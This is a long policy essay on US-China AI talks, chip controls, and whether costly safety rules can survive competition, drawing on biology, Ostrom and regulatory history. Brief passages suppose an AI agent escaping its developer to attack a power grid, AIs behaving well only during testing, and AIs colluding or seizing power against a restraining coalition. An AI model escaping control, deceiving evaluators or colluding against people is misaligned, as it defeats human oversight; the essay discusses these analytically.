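Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects is attractive because it doesn't depend on trust. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an unmistakable attack, while a state that relied on sabotage would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence that a rival was close to a breakthrough. It might wait too long to prevent the breakthrough, or act on a false alarm and start a war with a nuclear power over an ordinary training run. Wrecking a data centre would also only delay the rival, because its researchers and methods would remain intact.

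Hendrycks and colleagues suggested making deterrence more stable by clarifying what would provoke each kind of response, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of each other's projects. The last suggestion raises much of the verification problem again. Deterrence also doesn't make superintelligence safe if somebody builds it. In November 2026 Wang himself wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than them, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

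### Agreements that would not limit development

Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, thinks limits on AI capability are unlikely. His piece in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, describes three narrower possibilities.

Reddy thinks incident notification is the most feasible option. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick message might stop Beijing from treating it as an act of war. Each side would have its own reason to send such a warning, so the agreement would need little verification. The agreement would be most useful when the sender had noticed the incident and was willing to admit it. The Straits Times cites a discouraging precedent from 1999, when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly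 bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

The two countries could also agree on how to test models. They might adopt common standards for what level of hacking ability is dangerous, how to check a test environment for weaknesses, and which incidents developers should report. These standards would not slow AI development by themselves, but a later limit would need something like them, since two governments cannot enforce a threshold that each measures differently.

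Reddy's third possibility is to control who uses a powerful model. Developers would verify users' identities before giving them access to advanced hacking abilities, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do in some programmes. Open-weight models would undermine such a rule. Chinese officials have discussed restricting overseas access to their country's most advanced models, which suggests they may also have concerns about openness.

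All three would be shallow agreements, in Downs and colleagues' sense, and would leave the race between developers largely unchanged. They could still reduce the chance that an accident leads to war, and give officials practice in exchanging information before they attempt anything harder.

### The US-Chinese talks

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted relief from US controls on chip exports. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formally establish one.

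Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first round of talks on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry confirmed the talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Mint. Trump was not offering a slowdown. He had said before the meeting that superintelligence, his preferred term for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China took the same position.

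In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. But a week later the governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

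Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. At that week's summit of Pacific economies, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

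United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. There appear to have been no public reports of it by 5 December, so it is unclear whether it took place. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri had suggested that future talks cover what developers must do before they release a system, an ambitious subject. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in December.

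Xi talks about human control of AI more readily than Trump does, but his government objects to measures that would keep Chinese developers from catching up. A freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead, as it would with nuclear warheads. China therefore has reason to prefer rules on testing and incidents to a cap on capability, unless it comes to see more capable AI as a threat to itself.

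### Do chip controls make a slowdown easier?

The United States restricts which AI chips China can buy. The best chip Chinese companies can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says they have ordered few. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop them from renting more advanced chips in other countries. The new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

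Supporters of such controls argue that a larger lead gives American developers time to be careful. A company that pauses for three months could lose a three-month lead, but not a one-year lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a leader who knows that the runner-up is far behind has less reason to cut precautions, which supports part of this argument. Controls also keep more of the world's chips in countries that might agree to monitor them. Scher and colleagues' treaty relies on these controls to stop outsiders from undermining it.

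The new rule could affect a large share of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing would be in rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent would come from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If the United States cut off both completely, Chinese developers would lose about 40 per cent of their advanced computing. Efficiency gains could make up for that in a little under six months at the threefold yearly rate, or in about two months at the 16-fold rate. This rough calculation ignores growth in China's own chip production and assumes that training would lose the same share as other uses. It suggests that the rule could allow months more for safety work, but probably not years.

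Critics reply that controls make an agreement less likely. China came to the Geneva talks to get the controls removed. World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險* (2026) reports that on 1 December China's commerce ministry listed the new rule and US sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups among measures that depart from what the two presidents had agreed. A commentator quoted by Asia Times before the US elections predicted that Washington would concede nothing on technology and use the talks to set rules in its own favour. Controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chips. Bessent thinks China is many years behind, but if it succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to track the world's supply through a few foreign companies.

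The controls have not ended the talks so far. China threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of export restrictions on gallium and other minerals that American manufacturers need. According to The Straits Times, Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that it could still retaliate later. A few days before the extension, the same newspaper's *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described divisions within the US administration that gave Beijing a reason to stay on good terms with Trump. China's restraint may therefore reflect its interest in trade more than a willingness to limit AI.

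The Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington should refuse to trade chips for Chinese safety commitments, as it did in 2024. Such a trade would give China something immediately useful in return for promises that nobody can yet check well. Better verification could weaken this objection. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could confirm how a buyer used its chips, it could allow sales for harmless purposes instead of banning sales to whole countries, and US companies would gain revenue from the monitoring.

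Whether controls lead to more caution also depends on how the United States uses the time they gain it. No US law requires developers to use a longer lead for safety work, and Trump wants to use it to stay ahead. He has also suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones have replaced them. Without a domestic limit, American developers may use the extra months to build more capable models, and Chinese developers will be further behind with no more reason to slow down.

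## If rules are themselves subject to selection, can any rule last?

A limit on AI development lasts only while the governments and companies that could end it choose to keep it. Because they also compete with one another, there is a pessimistic argument about what they will choose:

1. Actors under competitive pressure make the rules, enforce them and decide whether to keep them.
2. These actors tend to weaken or abandon the rules that cost them most.
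3. The rules that would do most to offset competitive pressure are among the most costly.
4. The rules that last will therefore do little to offset it.

This is a regress argument, because a higher authority appointed to protect the rules would face the same pressure, and so would any authority set over that one. The evidence on regulatory capture fits the argument, since California's legislators dropped audits and cut penalties after companies objected. But the second premise describes only a tendency. The conclusion follows if that tendency is strong, works against good rules, and is not counteracted.

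### Weak pressure and useful rules

Even steady pressure can take years to remove a rule. A law with a 10 per cent chance of repeal each year has a 59 per cent chance of surviving for five years. Five years may be long enough if the law is needed only until researchers learn to control more capable systems. Repeal is also difficult because a bill to end a law usually has to go through the same legislative steps as the bill that created it.

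Some costly rules have lasted for decades. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the US Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works before they sell it. Clinical trials are expensive and drug companies compete hard, but the requirement is still in force.

Competitors may even want such a rule. The 1962 law protects a company with an effective drug from rivals that would sell useless ones. US nuclear operators have paid for inspections of one another since 1979, because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. The third premise overlooks the difference between what a rule costs a company and how far it sets that company behind its rivals. A mandatory wait for every developer, for example, is costly but puts none of them behind the others.

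Good institutions can also spread by imitation. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* models people who decide whom to help using either their own opinion of others or a public institution's ratings. Reliance on the institution can spread as people copy those who do well. Whether it does depends on the institution's size and how much bad behaviour it tolerates.

### Restraint in insect colonies and foraging bands

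A group can also suppress selection among its members. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker is more closely related to her own son than to the queen's, so she would gain by laying. But the queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters, and a worker is less related to a half-sister's son than to the queen's. Workers therefore eat one another's eggs. At most about one worker in a thousand has active ovaries.

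In *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006), Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine wasp species and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species that policed them more effectively. Milius reported in Science News that workers in more closely related colonies were more likely to lay, so close kinship did not explain this restraint. According to *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004), policing can remove the incentive to cheat as well as punish cheating. A worker whose eggs will almost certainly be eaten does better to help the colony.

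Bees avoid the regress of enforcers needing enforcers because the workers that police benefit from it. A worker that eats an egg laid by a half-sister helps her own closer relatives, so no other bees have to make her do it.

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described more complete forms of suppression in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). In these transitions, units that once reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as when single cells formed bodies. *Evolutionary Connectionism* explains that this reduces differences in success within the group, which lets selection act on differences between groups.

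Biologists disagree about how much policing contributed to these transitions. In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) reviews Jacobus Boomsma's argument that policing mattered little at the start because there was little conflict to resolve. In a family founded by one pair that mates for life, a worker is as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring. Bourke replies that early insect colonies still had conflicts, for example over which female would replace the queen. If Boomsma is right, policing is better at preserving a union of individuals with matching interests than at creating one among rivals, so it would be less useful for bringing competing AI developers together.

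People have managed to restrain rivals who were not close relatives. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed 48 small societies in 1993 and described what he called a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the rank and file band together against anyone who tries to dominate them. They might ridicule a would-be leader, ignore his orders, move away or, in extreme cases, kill him. Weapons helped because they let a weak person threaten a strong one. Boehm thought the desire to dominate survived and people hid it while the group was watching, so the group could never stop enforcing its rules.

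A national government can restrain companies in roughly this way, because it can fine or close them. The comparison fits states much less well. No world authority can police the strongest of them, and any of five countries can veto action by the United Nations Security Council. A colony has thousands of workers, while two states lead in frontier AI, and a coalition of the others might not outweigh either. States also do not reproduce, so no higher authority can restrain them by controlling reproduction. They would have to agree to give up particular powers.

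The members of the European Union have done this to some extent. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, ruling that Ireland's favourable treatment of the company was an illegal subsidy. Ireland fought the order but lost in the EU's highest court in 2024. EU members had accepted this authority over decades, in return for access to a shared market. Nobody has offered the United States and China a comparable bargain over AI.

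### When the careful bloc grows faster

Even without a world authority, careful practice could spread if groups of countries that enforce it outgrow those that do not. Models of multilevel selection represent this by dividing success into a part that arises within groups and a part that arises between them, as *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* explains. The Price equation can do the same. Let Z be the share of a bloc's firms that are careful, and let W be the factor by which the bloc's number of firms grows. Averaging over the blocs, each counted by its initial number of firms, gives the change in the careful share of the whole industry:

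Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z)/W̄ + E(W ΔZ)/W̄

The first term on the right is again selection, but between blocs. The second term is the change within blocs, which includes both careless firms outgrowing careful ones and firms changing their own practices.

In a made-up example, two blocs start with 1,000 firms each. Bloc A is mostly careful and grows, but some of its firms become careless. Bloc B is mostly careless and does not grow.

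| | Firms at start | Careful at start | Firms at end | Careful at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 1,300 | 988 (76%) |
| Bloc B | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 1,000 | 150 (15%) |
| Both | 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) | 2,300 | 1,138 (49.5%) |

Bloc A's faster growth adds 3.9 percentage points to the careful share of the industry, but the decline inside the blocs takes away 4.4. If better enforcement holds compliance in bloc A at 78 per cent, two percentage points higher than it would otherwise be, the decline takes away only 3.3 points, and the careful share of the industry rises to 50.6 per cent instead of falling.

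The gain would not last, however. Suppose that bloc A keeps growing at the same rate while its share of careful firms falls by two points a period, and that bloc B's share falls by five points a period until it has no careful firms left. The careful share of the whole industry rises to about 57 per cent in the eighth period and then falls. By then bloc A contains almost nine-tenths of all firms, so its growth can raise the industry's careful share only a little further, and the slow decline within bloc A outweighs that effect. Competition between blocs can therefore delay the loss of care, but care will last only if enforcement stops the decline.

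The example also assumes that the careful bloc grows faster. If neither bloc grew, the careful share would fall to 45.5 per cent. A careful bloc might grow faster if customers trusted its products more, or if it refused to trade with outsiders, as members of the Montreal Protocol did.

### Regulators who respond to incentives

The outcome inside a bloc depends on whether its regulators keep enforcing the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this. Co-author The Anh Han had mostly assumed enforcement in earlier race models. In the new model, users decide whether to adopt AI, developers whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators whether to enforce them. Members of each group copy peers who are doing better.

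Let x be the share of users who adopt AI and y the share of developers who comply. A regulator receives funding R when a user adopts AI. Enforcement costs the regulator c, and punishing a violator costs a further v. The government may also pay it a reward b for each violator it catches. The table shows how much better off a regulator is if it enforces the rules than if it does nothing.

| Arrangement | Gain from enforcing | Usual result |
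|---|---|---|
| Nobody distinguishes good regulators from bad ones | −c − x(1 − y)v | Enforcement dies out |
| The government rewards regulators for catching violators | −c + x(1 − y)(b − v) | Enforcement can come and go |
| Users also adopt AI only where regulators enforce | −c + Rx + x(1 − y)(b − v) | Enforcement can last if it is cheap |

The gain in the top row is always negative because nothing compensates regulators for the work of imposing a fine, so they stop enforcing however large the fine is. A law could therefore set the penalties calculated from the race models and still fail.

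Rewards for catching violators have a different weakness, because they shrink as developers comply and leave fewer violators to catch. In one simulation, c is 0.5, b − v is 1.5 and every user adopts AI, so regulators gain from enforcing the rules only while more than a third of developers break them. Developers save 0.5 by breaking the rules and lose 1.5 if punished, so they comply only while more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. This creates a cycle in which violations bring back enforcement, enforcement brings compliance, and compliance makes regulators lax again.

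Discerning users can break this cycle by giving regulators a reason to enforce even when everyone complies. With R = 4 and c = 0.5, regulators gain from enforcing once more than one user in eight is discerning. But if c rises to 5, enforcement costs more than all the funding users can bring, so discerning users alone cannot break the cycle. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build their own capacity to test AI, subsidise good evaluators, and register models so that users can tell which checks each one has passed.

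In this model, every user knows whether the regulator is doing its job. In practice, developers redact evaluators' findings and California keeps some risk summaries confidential. Users also have little reason to refuse a useful product whose dangers fall on other people, so their judgment protects them better than it protects outsiders. *Trust or Check?* (2026) gives users more choices about when to check an AI system over repeated use, but does not let regulators adapt. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists the joint evolution of firms, users and regulators as a subject for future research.

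### Shared pastures and forests

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had for centuries kept rules against their members' short-term interests. A shared pasture is easy to ruin, because each farmer gains by grazing another cow while all bear the damage. But the Swiss village of Törbel had written rules for its pastures by 1483. One rule let a farmer send to the summer pasture only as many cows as he could feed through the winter.

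In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared lasting arrangements of this sort with ones that had failed, and drew up eight design principles. AI governance meets some of them better than others:

| Ostrom's principle | Position among AI developers |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Frontier developers are easy to identify, but open-weight models let others in |
| Rules that fit local conditions and share costs fairly | A freeze would favour whoever is ahead |
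| A say in the rules for those who must follow them | Companies have a large say |
| Monitors who answer to the users, or are users | Evaluators depend on the company's invitation |
| Penalties that begin small and increase | New York's fines rise from $1 million to $3 million |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Most disputes go to court |
| Freedom from outside interference in making rules | Antitrust law restricts agreements between companies |
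| Several layers of organisation for large systems | State and national rules exist, but no binding international limit |

In 2010 Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 studies of shared resources and found that the principles were well supported. Ostrom's own cases were small, each involving 50 to 15,000 people in a single country. Those people expected to depend on the same pasture or canal for the rest of their lives, and none of them could take sole control of it. A developer that expects AGI to bring lasting dominance has much less reason to care about its reputation in later dealings.

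Ostrom's cases still leave open the question of who keeps the monitors honest. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) suggests an answer based on one of them, the communal forests of rural Japan. It was hard to see who had taken too much wood, so villagers hired "detectives" to catch and fine offenders. A detective could take bribes, but his neighbours would probably notice, and he would lose his good name. Reputation could not stop villagers from taking too much wood, but it could solve the easier problem of keeping the detectives honest.

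Lie-Panis and colleagues show mathematically that this can work if contributing to the institution requires less sacrifice and is more visible than the conduct it enforces, and if the institution turns each contribution into enough reward, punishment or monitoring. In one illustration, contributing requires a third as much sacrifice as cooperating, and people are three times as likely to see it. The regress then stops because ordinary concern for reputation is enough to keep the monitors doing their job. For AI, this favours duties that outsiders can easily check, such as a regulator's duty to publish its inspections on time, because the public cannot judge whether a model is safe.

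### The remedies of Hendrycks and Rönn

Hendrycks proposes remedies at several levels. One is to give an AI the objective of following a simulated "moral parliament", in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, so no single theory controls the AI's behaviour. Hendrycks would also add internal safeguards, since an AI might behave well only during testing. One safeguard is an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks unacceptable actions. Other AI systems could also inspect a model for signs of deception.

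Hendrycks's main remedy for AI systems that are already malicious is an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and people that would restrain any AI that tried to seize power. It is modelled on Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy. Hendrycks concedes that the coalition would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined, and disastrous if its members colluded against people.

On their own, these safeguards are also subject to selection. A conscience that blocks an AI's profitable actions puts the AI's owner at a disadvantage, so owners will be tempted to weaken it unless their rivals have to install one too. Hendrycks's plan therefore relies on regulation and on cooperation between countries.

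Kristian Rönn, who founded the carbon-accounting company Normative, would rely less on governments. In his book *The Darwinian Trap* he proposes a "reputational market", in which people would bet on how much good or harm a company will do. The bets would produce a score, and any firm that traded with a low-scoring company would lower its own score. If an AI developer looked likely to enable a terrorist attack, the chip maker TSMC might stop supplying it to protect TSMC's score. If TSMC kept supplying the developer, ASML, which supplies TSMC's machines, could press TSMC to stop. Rönn would place pension funds, which manage $51 trillion in rich countries, at the end of this chain of pressure.

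This plan is attractive because suppliers and investors do not compete with the developer they judge. Chemical manufacturers could enforce standards on distributors for the same reason. But TSMC would lose revenue by refusing an order, and would gain by refusing only if it expected ASML and the pension funds to punish it for accepting. The scheme is therefore a stag hunt among suppliers. It also depends on a credible score, and Rönn notes that different agencies' ratings of companies' social and environmental conduct have an average correlation of only 54 per cent, compared with at least 94 per cent for credit ratings. He expects bets to work better because they reward accuracy, but that is doubtful for the worst AI disasters, since nobody could collect on a correct prediction of human extinction. Rönn does not think the market would be enough on its own, and has also supported laws such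 as the EU's AI Act.

### Features that help a rule survive

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines what happened to major US reforms after Congress passed them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks, but lobbyists soon won new ones. Airline deregulation, which began in 1978, lasted because new low-cost airlines depended on it and the old carriers reorganised their routes around it. Patashnik concludes that a reform is more likely to last if it disrupts the alliances that opposed it and leads companies to invest on the assumption that it will continue.

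An AI rule could gain defenders among evaluators, insurers, security firms and developers that have already paid to comply. The Montreal Protocol gained support this way from companies that made substitutes for the chemicals it banned. But these groups may defend whatever earns them money, such as routine audits that find nothing.

**Independent funding.** A regulator that depends on a yearly budget can lose its money when it offends a powerful company. Industry fees avoid this but create other pressures. Since 1992 US drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which promises in return to meet review deadlines. The arrangement expires every five years, so the agency has to negotiate with the companies it regulates. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. An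 AI regulator would be safer with a permanent levy that did not depend on how fast it approved models, though a hostile legislature could still cut it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the central bank instead of a yearly budget, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half.

**Assigned evaluators.** The evidence for this feature is unusually good. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories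 reduced their pollution. The experiment cannot separate the effect of assignment from that of the checks. Pollution is also easier for a second auditor to measure again than the risks of an AI model.

**Automatic updating.** A rule can weaken without anyone voting to weaken it, which the political scientist Jacob Hacker calls drift. California's maximum fine of $1 million matters less to a developer as its revenue grows, while a fine set as a percentage of revenue keeps pace. Likewise, a fixed compute threshold covers a smaller share of capable models as training becomes more efficient. If the law includes regular adjustments, opponents have to win a vote to stop them. But estimates of efficiency gains vary so widely that a fixed formula for the threshold could soon be badly wrong. It might be better for the threshold to fall automatically each year unless a regulator publishes reasons to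 set it elsewhere.

**Several enforcers.** Several enforcers help most when they depend on different people for money and votes. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions only during official tests, and the German authorities did not expose it. A nonprofit paid for tests on American roads, which in 2014 found emissions far above the legal limit. California and federal regulators, who had less reason to protect Volkswagen than its home government did, pressed the company until it confessed in 2015. If the same companies fund campaigns in every state, 50 attorneys general may provide less protection than 50 with separate backers would. Companies also have a reason to seek a single national regulator, which they can influence more easily than many separate ones.

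Each of these features makes a rule harder to weaken, but somebody has to enact them first. That is most likely after a scandal or disaster, when politicians briefly have more to gain from strict rules than from companies' support.

### When states need their citizens less

All these defences assume that governments will keep needing the public's support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that AI could end this dependence. It argues that states and economies serve people's interests partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because states and economies can't function without people's labour. The argument does not assume that AI systems rebel or that anyone plans to take power.

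About 60 per cent of US national income goes to workers, who spend it on things they want. Governments tax those earnings, so they have reason to educate people and keep them healthy. They also need soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and both can refuse. If AI did nearly all of this work more cheaply, governments could live on taxes from AI companies and keep order with machines. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the result would risk much less.

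Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which rely on oil revenue and so can be less responsive to their citizens. They also expect competition to drive the change, because a country that insisted on human officials and soldiers might fall behind one that did not.

Attempts to fix the problem in one part of society may shift it to another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would not starve, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue and strengthening democratic institutions. But they warn that the more burdensome a restriction is, the greater the incentive to get round it, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

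This is a more serious threat to rules than ordinary lobbying. In Peltzman's theory, a politician gives an industry less than it wants because voters can withdraw their support. If that support matters less, the politician does best by giving the industry more of what it wants, even if voters are just as alarmed.

One reply is that people can have political power without being productive. Retired people do little paid work, but democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those votes count only because soldiers and officials would resist a government that ignored them, and that AI might replace the soldiers and officials too.

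The evidence from oil states is also mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil has helped authoritarian governments survive since the 1970s, whereas Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found in 2011 that oil had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But governments with oil still need people to serve in their armies, so no state has yet tested what happens when a government can do without its people almost entirely.

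*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. The objection is fair because people who are losing their livelihoods can strike, protest and vote for limits while governments still need them. Whether they act in time depends on how quickly AI replaces them and how clearly they see it happening. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic growth to hide the loss of influence at first, since people could become richer while their share of power shrank.

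Timing therefore matters in this argument, because governments still rely on people for most of their revenue and nearly all of their soldiers and judges, which gives the public leverage it might later lose. The public could use that leverage to require human judges and human command of the police, or to give citizens a direct share in AI companies. Such rules would be easier to keep if rival countries adopted them too, because a government that thought it was losing a war by relying on human soldiers would be under great pressure to replace them.
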